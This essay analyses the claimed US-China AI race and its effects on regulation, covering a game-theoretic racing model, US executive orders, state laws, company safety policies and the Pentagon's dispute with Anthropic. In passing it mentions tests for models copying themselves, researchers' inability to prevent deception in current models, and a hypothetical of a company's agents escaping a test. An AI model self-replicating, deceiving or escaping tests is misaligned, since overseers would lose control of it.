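The race also depends on how the two countries' regulatory burdens compare. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, although Sacks's complaint suggests that Chinese companies face no comparable rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Abiri cites, reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. The early delay undermines both Abiri's claim that rules impose little burden and the claim that only American companies would bear such burdens.

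### Whether speed without rules adds to security

Abiri's best point about security is that some dangers from AI don't depend on which country is ahead. If an American company publishes the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a virus, terrorists anywhere can use the model, and America's lead over China doesn't protect Americans. The first country to develop a dangerous ability also faces the danger first, probably before anyone has worked out good defences.

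His discussion of disinformation has less to do with the race. He recalls that a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved stock prices in May 2023, and he wants rules that would require labels on synthetic images and make platforms liable for foreseeable harm. Congress could pass such rules without restricting how frontier models are trained, so even someone who believes the US is in a race with China could support them.

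Abiri considers the argument, which he associates with OpenAI head Sam Altman, that democracies should build more powerful future systems first so that those systems reflect democratic values. He answers that authoritarian governments could steal or copy an American system and remove its safeguards. That risk is a reason for caution about building the system, but also for better security around its weights. A company that moved fast and guarded its weights well would partly avoid his objection.

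Supporters of rapid development also say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how they fail. Abiri replies that researchers with full access still can't prevent deception in current models, but this doesn't show that they would do as well without it. His better answer is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some genetic research agreed on levels of containment and then resumed it. A rule could similarly let researchers study a dangerous model inside a secure laboratory while preventing the company from selling it.

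Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead gives a country time for safety is harder to dismiss, but a national lead doesn't give any particular company time to spare. Suppose one American company is eight months ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of an American competitor. If it spends two months on tests, the competitor will overtake it, so it may skip them even though the delay would still leave the country well ahead of China. A rule that applied to both companies would let the country use part of its lead for safety without changing which company came first. So someone who values the lead because it gives time for safety has a reason to support at least some rules, unless they trust the companies to slow down together voluntarily.

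### A model of two racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study when racing teams neglect safety. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

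A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore choose the lower safety level if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

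With *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The follower could win with a safety of 0.3, but letting the leader win is worth the same to it (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.42 it would get from losing. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80% although neither team's capability has changed. If *e* were 0.2 or lower, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

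Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. If there are two teams, and their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 52% | 67% |
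| Both teams' capabilities | 35% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind or only slightly ahead has a reason to rush and take chances. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With *e* = 1 and full information, it rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Hostile rhetoric can raise enmity (*e*) without changing anyone's technology. If a speech persuades officials that a rival's victory would end their way of life, they become more willing to accept a dangerous system of their own. In the example with a known lead, the follower's enmity sets the limit on the leader's safety. If China is behind, American speeches therefore affect safety mainly by influencing Chinese leaders.

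An anecdote in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* fits this account. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how much hostility changed, and chip controls may affect Chinese leaders' views more than speeches do.

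The model supports part of the race argument, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer and a country that adopts strict rules alone can lose. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.4 and a law requires the American team, which leads by 0.2, to be completely safe. The Chinese team could then win with a safety of just under 0.8. But the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to about 20%, which benefits the rest of the world. The American team would value this outcome slightly less, at 0.48 instead of 0.5, because it dislikes losing. Someone with less enmity towards China would prefer the law.

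The model also treats being more capable and cutting corners as separate things. Abolishing a safety rule lowers *s* and leaves Δ unchanged. More research money or tighter chip controls could increase Δ, though controls might also make the rival more hostile. If Δ rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while *e* rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would remain at 0.5. Removing a rule that slows research without making anyone safer would also increase Δ, and supporters of deregulation would say many rules are like this.

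The model simplifies real races. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams may be unsure of each other's capabilities and may feel different levels of enmity. They also exclude enmity above 1, so the model doesn't cover a leader who would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Its teams have fixed capabilities and can't sabotage each other or steal the winning system. The basic version has no inspectors or treaties, although the paper recommends agreements that would move the teams to a safer outcome. The model helps show how hostility and a small lead interact, but its percentages are not forecasts.

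*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later paper that models competition between states, finds that a bigger lead is not always safer. When the countries are highly adversarial and the follower is fairly close behind, the follower is willing to deploy a risky technology to try to gain an advantage. Under those conditions, the risk they share falls if the follower catches up. A policy that kept China permanently one step behind might therefore make it most willing to take such risks.

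### Whether there is one race

In both models the teams want to reach the same goal. A race for superintelligence would need a finish line and at least two countries trying to reach it, so rivals who merely work fast are not in a race. According to a post on the AI Impacts blog, many people can be building AI quickly even if going faster is not in their interest, in which case they have chosen a bad strategy. The distinction matters when companies use the race to excuse imposing risks on others, or to give up on coordination because they assume their rivals will never slow down.

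Experts disagree about whether either country can win the AI race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls the competition "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but a different contest for everyone else. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, maintains that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and say that the race isn't worth running.

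American officials have also meant different things by winning the race. According to Transformer, important members of Biden's administration came to believe that the first country to build AGI might gain irreversible dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Sacks later defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips.

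Safety rules would affect a race to AGI differently from a competition for customers. A month spent on testing could be a serious setback in the race, but when companies are competing for customers, testing might help to sell the product, as it does with aircraft. A politician who opposes safety rules because they would cause a few months' delay, but supports selling advanced chips to China, needs to explain which contest the country is in.

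Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom Abiri cites, thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, each country tries to protect itself, the other feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if there is no point at which one country wins. If Scharre is right, telling Americans that there is no race won't remove the danger, because each government's efforts to protect itself can still alarm the other.

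*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. Both could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) challenges the story that China and the United States are racing for a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that people could make the story true by acting on it. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also warns that talk of a race hides many of the political and economic conditions that shape AI.

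People have invoked a race with China before with little evidence. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that he asked for billions in government funding. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman stood to gain from the claim, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason to look for evidence from sources other than companies seeking money or lighter regulation.

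### What China says it wants, and what its rules require

Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a competition. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". These public statements show what Xi wanted officials to hear, but not whether China is trying to build superintelligence.

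China's plans suggest more ordinary aims. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may not mean superintelligence.

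Government actions and investment support the same conclusion. China's government had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which, according to the article, a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

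This is reasonable evidence against the claim that Beijing is already running a crash programme. It is weaker evidence about what China would do if an American company came close to superintelligence, since a government can change its plans or keep some of them secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which the Transformer article is based, so his support is not independent confirmation. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder funded think tanks that the article says influenced Biden's policy on China.

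China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The government softened the draft by dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that Abiri calls unrealistic. Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the industry. By March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

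Both sides of the American debate can cite China's record. Chinese companies face more binding national AI rules than many American politicians suggest, and the Chinese government was willing to delay a major company's chatbot. But a check for forbidden political content doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A fair comparison has to look at each type of rule separately, because a serious safety rule could burden American developers more than Chinese ones even though China regulates chatbots more strictly.

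Each government's stated position on international rules also gives the other a reason to expect it to refuse limits. Washington has rejected strict limits on frontier models because it says authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing endorses general principles of responsible AI but warns against any arrangement that might hold back its progress. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, China's delegate said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. These positions don't show what either government would accept in return for limits on its rival. Talks on AI that the two countries agreed to hold after Trump and Xi met in September 2026 may provide better evidence.

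## What the race argument has changed in law and in company safety rules

American officials often cited a race with China when they changed AI policy between January 2025 and August 2026, but a stated reason isn't always the one that mattered. A president who dislikes a rule for its politics, or a company that finds it expensive, can cite China to win over people who don't share those objections. A rough test is whether the same people would probably have made the same decision if China had no AI industry. Another is whether the measure would speed up frontier AI at all.

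### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's order of October 2023, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies, mostly required frontier developers to report to the government. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text published in the Federal Register, required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. The tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners also had to report the location of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could in theory finish a 10^26-operation training run in less than 12 days.

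Biden also relied on national security, but he used it to get information from companies. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The duty did not let officials block a model's release.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The revocation (Federal Register, 2025) lists it between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons were diversity programmes, immigration and "climate extremism". He did not mention China or any harm to AI companies.

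Three days later, Trump gave a reason specific to AI in a second order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called Biden's policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and said that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy, which implies a rival, though he didn't name one. He also told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

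Dislike of regulation and of Biden's politics was probably enough to cause the revocation of his order. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to revoke it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Having to report the results of tests they were already running can't have slowed leading companies much. The order's main threshold survives in the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act.

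### What companies asked the White House to do

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a new AI plan. Just Security, a law and policy journal, summarised the replies and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. The organisations that replied drew very different conclusions from it.

| Organisation | What it wanted | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese competitors "enjoy unfettered access" to such data |
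| Google | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models | Conflicting rules would slow American development |
| Google | No compulsory disclosure of trade secrets or model designs | Disclosure could help people get around safeguards |
| Anthropic | A government testing institute with legal powers | New models could help people make biological or cyber weapons |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | No limits on open models | Limits would give up leadership to foreign adversaries |
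| Center for Data Innovation | A rethink of chip export controls | The controls hurt American firms without slowing China much |

OpenAI called the copyright question a "matter of national security". Publishers, including the New York Times, were suing it at the time, so it had a large financial interest in the answer. Its argument has some merit, because a developer that pays for data is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. But having to buy licences mainly raises a developer's costs, while losing access to the data could make its model worse.

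Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, also complained that a Biden rule on chip exports put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. Anthropic's request is harder to explain by self-interest, since government tests would take up its time too. But a company that already tests its models carefully has less to lose from a testing requirement than a careless competitor.

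These submissions don't prove that lobbying changed policy. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the White House and may already have agreed with the companies.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as permission for industry to move as fast as it liked, "all in the name of global competition". The plan, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

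The plan told agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and to reconsider investigations the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, opened under Biden. Agencies that fund AI projects were to consider a state's AI rules before giving it money. The plan left room for "prudent" state laws that don't restrict innovation too much, but didn't define them. It also told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The guide is voluntary, so removing them would do little to help America build a better model sooner, and ideology explains the change much better than competition with China does.

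Elsewhere in the plan, officials used national security to argue for safety research. They noted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to trust in defence work where lives are at stake. They recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and better government tests. Someone who wanted to win a military competition could support all this without caring about regulation.

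The plan also encouraged companies to publish the weights of their models, because American models might become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide. Chinese developers can download those models too, so the policy is odd for a government whose main aim is to keep a technical lead. It makes sense if the race is for customers, which is close to how Sacks defined it.

### How the freeze on state laws failed

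Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Cruz raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, where Altman told him that complying with 50 sets of rules was very difficult to imagine. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that supporters said differing state laws made it harder for American firms to compete with China. Republicans put the ban in Trump's tax and spending bill and later changed it so that states would have to stop regulating AI to receive federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

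The freeze was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also supported it. After it failed, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that America was in a global race and should not "shackle" its AI companies. Cruz had also made the more ordinary argument that differing state rules would hold back the market.

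According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, opponents of the moratorium included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The protection these people wanted had little to do with competition with China.

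The final vote of 99 to 1 makes the race argument look less successful than it was. The weekend before, Cruz had agreed on a five-year version of the freeze with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It exempted some laws protecting children and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Cruz thought it would have passed easily. But Blackburn withdrew her support, and once the freeze was sure to fail, Cruz voted to remove it. Afterwards he listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but left out the Republican governors.

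In the Copenhagen School's terms, the freeze's supporters named a rival and asked for an unusual restriction on the states, and their audience refused. But the senators could refuse without rejecting the idea of a race. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that removing the freeze would help Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Companies' wish to avoid compliance costs seems to be the best explanation for the proposal, and they and their allies seem to have hoped that concern about China would get it passed.

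### The December 2025 order against state laws

Five months after the vote, Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. His first reason in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He added that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders.

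The order also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws within 90 days. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such state laws as forcing companies to embed diversity, equity and inclusion in their models.

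The choice of targets suggests that the race was not the main consideration. Trump's example was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which would affect companies that use AI to choose employees or tenants but would barely delay anyone training a frontier model. In the order, Trump called for a federal law that would leave most state rules on data centres alone, even though a town that blocks a data centre can delay a frontier developer by months. Officials trying to remove the laws that slow AI down most would probably have started with restrictions on data centres.

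The proposed federal law would also leave state child safety laws in place, which addressed one of the objections that had defeated the freeze. Ideology and the need for votes explain the list better than competition with China does. The complaint about start-ups is more persuasive, because a company with ten employees may struggle to follow rules that a large company has lawyers to handle.

The American Security Project, a defence think tank, opposed the order on security grounds. Its *U.S. National Security Risks with Artificial Intelligence* argues that less oversight would leave Americans more exposed to attacks, and cites a criminal who used an Anthropic model to hack and extort 17 organisations. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI, but it doesn't show that a state law would have stopped these attacks.

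In March 2026 the White House followed up with a legislative framework. McGuire writes that it focused on overriding state rules while supporting some federal protections for children.

### Security as a reason for testing

By May 2026 the administration was preparing to test frontier models before their release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks, who had left his White House post, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

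Trump signed an AI executive order on 2 June. BGR calls it "scaled-back", but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed order. The appeal to America's lead in AI delayed the order by 12 days, but it is less clear whether the appeal also weakened the order.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, to use classified tests to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and repair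 software flaws, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities get defensive AI tools. It rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Biden had required companies to hand over the results of their own tests for several dangers, including biological weapons. Trump's order lets the government examine the model itself, but only for hacking abilities and only if the company agrees.

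A voluntary scheme can also disadvantage the companies that join. Suppose two companies finish similar models on 1 September, and one gives the government the full 30 days. Its partners get the model on 1 October, a month after the other company's customers. The first company might still join to earn officials' trust or government contracts. But a company that believes it is in a close race has a reason to stay out. A compulsory test would remove that reason by delaying both companies.

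This order was clearly in part a response to officials' fear that criminals and foreign governments would use AI to attack American systems. The race argument worked against making the tests compulsory. In the order's opening paragraph, Trump attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

### Britain and the European Union

Britain also shifted its language from safety to security in February 2025, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing frontier models. Kyle wanted to protect the public while helping the economy grow, and he didn't claim that Britain was racing a particular enemy. The change narrowed the institute's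 work but didn't loosen any rules on companies, because Britain had no frontier AI law.

The European Union made a larger legal change by postponing most of the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

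The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to cut costs and make European firms more competitive. In 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Lobbying and the late standards seem enough to explain the decision, though European leaders had also worried for years about falling behind both America and China. The delay gave more time to companies that use AI in sensitive decisions. It did not cover the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. Those duties had begun to apply in August 2025.

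### Companies that made safety depend on their competitors

Some AI companies have changed their safety rules to account for the race. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous models to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

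Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its 2023 pledge to pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In place of the pledge, the company promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

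Anthropic's policy change is the clearest case in the period of a race argument weakening a safety rule. Anthropic stated the reason openly, and it matches what the rule now requires. Pausing would also have cost the company a great deal of revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. The race was between companies, and Anthropic would have had the same reason to change its policy if all its competitors had been American. We can therefore learn little about China from the decision.

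The argument is reasonable for one company, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a team with a small lead has to take risks to stay in front. But it causes a problem when every company adopts the same policy. Suppose three companies each promise to pause for safety only if they are at least six months ahead. At most one can meet that condition. If all three are within a month of each other, none has to pause, even though companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race. A law that bound all three would avoid this problem.

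### Lower standards for military AI

When armed forces use AI, mistakes do more immediate harm. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to weaken the standards that military technology normally has to meet. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

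They compare AI with nuclear power and draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should expose people to a risk of at most about one death per 10,000 people a year, and that designers should aim for one per 100 million. If everyone in a country of 340 million faced those risks, the first would mean 34,000 deaths a year and the second about three. With a range that wide, much depends on who sets the limit. Even during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let the public's institutions decide how much of it to accept.

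Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both jobs. They also object to companies using engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much looser checks than those terms once meant. They think hurried adoption could leave America weaker against China, because adversaries would exploit flaws in systems the military had come to rely on.

One reply is that armies have always accepted more danger in war, and that an imperfect AI may still be better than a tired analyst. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An average error rate is useful only if test conditions resemble those of the war. Suppose analysts misidentify 5 targets in 100 and an AI system misidentifies 2, so the AI looks safer. If its errors cluster when an enemy changes its camouflage, it might misidentify 40 of the next 100,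 while the analysts, who make different mistakes, notice that something is wrong.

Their claim that standards have weakened needs qualifying, because they also say that governments have not yet agreed on acceptable levels of risk for AI. They mean that long-established defence standards should apply to AI as they do to other equipment. Events since their paper appeared lend support to the claim. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that the Pentagon had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its makers intend. In June a presidential memorandum sped up the adoption of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies and revoked Biden's earlier memorandum, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration*. Biden's policy had barred some uses, such as removing human control over decisions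 to launch nuclear weapons.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memo also called for contracts that let the military put AI to "any lawful use". Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified work and wanted its contract to keep prohibiting their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. In this case an AI company wanted a stricter standard than the military did, which doesn't fit Khlaaf and Myers West's account of who lowers standards.

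Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the limits. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain label. The Pentagon formally applied it in early March under two procurement laws meant mainly to keep equipment that an adversary might sabotage out of government systems.

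Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and the label under one law. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and gave this concern more weight than the financial harm to one company. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether the government may use such laws against an American company over the terms of a contract.

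The race with China played a fairly small part in the dispute. Anthropic's two limits did not slow its development of new models, and Hegseth could buy from other companies. Within hours OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement, which it said also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. The dispute seems to have been mainly about who decides how the military uses AI, and about hostility to Anthropic's politics. National security concerns still helped the government in the appeals court, where judges were wary of interfering in wartime.

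### Chip sales and state laws

Fear of losing to China has probably not driven American policy throughout, since the government has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

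Sacks argues that Chinese AI should run on American chips, which makes these sales part of a race for customers. But people can use a race to justify either banning a sale or approving it, so the race can't explain which they choose. Nvidia wanted the Chinese market, and the government wanted a share of the money. McGuire recommends nearly the opposite policy, which is to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China to protect the American lead, and use the room this creates to test models and regulate AI at home. The administration gave up some of that lead by approving the sales, while telling the states that they couldn't risk regulating AI.

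Several states passed rules anyway. California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected the freeze. Large developers there can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and Illinois later passed one too.

The frontier laws were weaker than their first supporters had wanted. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, mostly because technology companies lobbied against them. The companies still have to publish plans and report accidents, and two of the most prominent, OpenAI and Anthropic, have said they can accept such rules.

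## What happens to policy made during a domestic crisis

California's and New York's AI laws came out of slow bargaining. A crisis can shorten that bargaining or let a president avoid it.

### Rallying to the leader

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller studied about 300 polls, taken between 1945 and January 1969, that asked Americans whether they approved of the president. He used regression to separately estimate the effects of time in office, economic slumps, war and major international events. Presidents tended to lose support over time but regained some after "rally round the flag" events, which he defined as international events that involved the president directly and were dramatic and sharply focused.

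A president's approval can rise even after a failure. John F. Kennedy's peaked after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Mueller thought this was partly because Kennedy had been in office for only three months and had not yet disappointed many people.

Researchers disagree about why the public rallies behind a president in a crisis. Some think people respond to danger with patriotism. Others think opposition politicians stop criticising the president, so voters hear mostly agreement and conclude that he is doing well. If the second explanation is right, the rally lasts only until the opposition starts criticising him again, so a president has a reason to discourage criticism.

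George W. Bush's approval rose by about 35 percentage points after the attacks of 11 September 2001, nearly three times Franklin Roosevelt's gain after Pearl Harbor. But the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) finds that only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War clearly raised a president's approval. When he wrote, two weeks after Trump began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, the strikes looked like another "non-bump".

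Mueller left out domestic events because riots, strikes and scandals are at least as likely to divide a country as to unite it. Who caused the shock probably matters more than where it happened. The 2001 attacks took place on American soil, but both parties could blame the same foreign group. When the cause is domestic, the parties can blame each other, or everyone can blame the leader. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's approval fell to 11% in a Gallup Korea poll after he declared martial law in December 2024.

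A leader in trouble at home has a reason to direct attention abroad. Political scientists have tested whether leaders start wars to do this, with mixed results, but talking about a foreign threat is much easier than fighting one. AI makes this kind of diversion fairly easy. When an American company's agents escape from a test, the obvious response is to ask what the company did wrong, but a president can instead ask the public to rally by presenting the accident as a reason to beat China.

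### Less time to object

Legislating quickly helps when a danger is growing, but it leaves less time to find mistakes. Suppose a bill contains 20 serious errors and outside lawyers find a quarter of the remaining ones each week. After two weeks about 11 are left, and after ten weeks about one. A legislature that waits ten weeks instead of two may therefore gain a great deal, but waiting two years may add little more.

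Haste also favours people who already have a proposal. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* describes a national emergency as "a virtual free-for-all" of plans that expand the government's power. But the same emergency helps both someone who wrote a sensible safety bill years earlier and someone who wants new surveillance powers.

### Emergency powers that already exist

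Presidents often don't need a new law to act in a crisis. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and use more than a hundred special powers contained in other statutes. Congress passed the act to restrain presidents, after finding that four emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. Presidents now have to name the powers they are using and renew the emergency every year.

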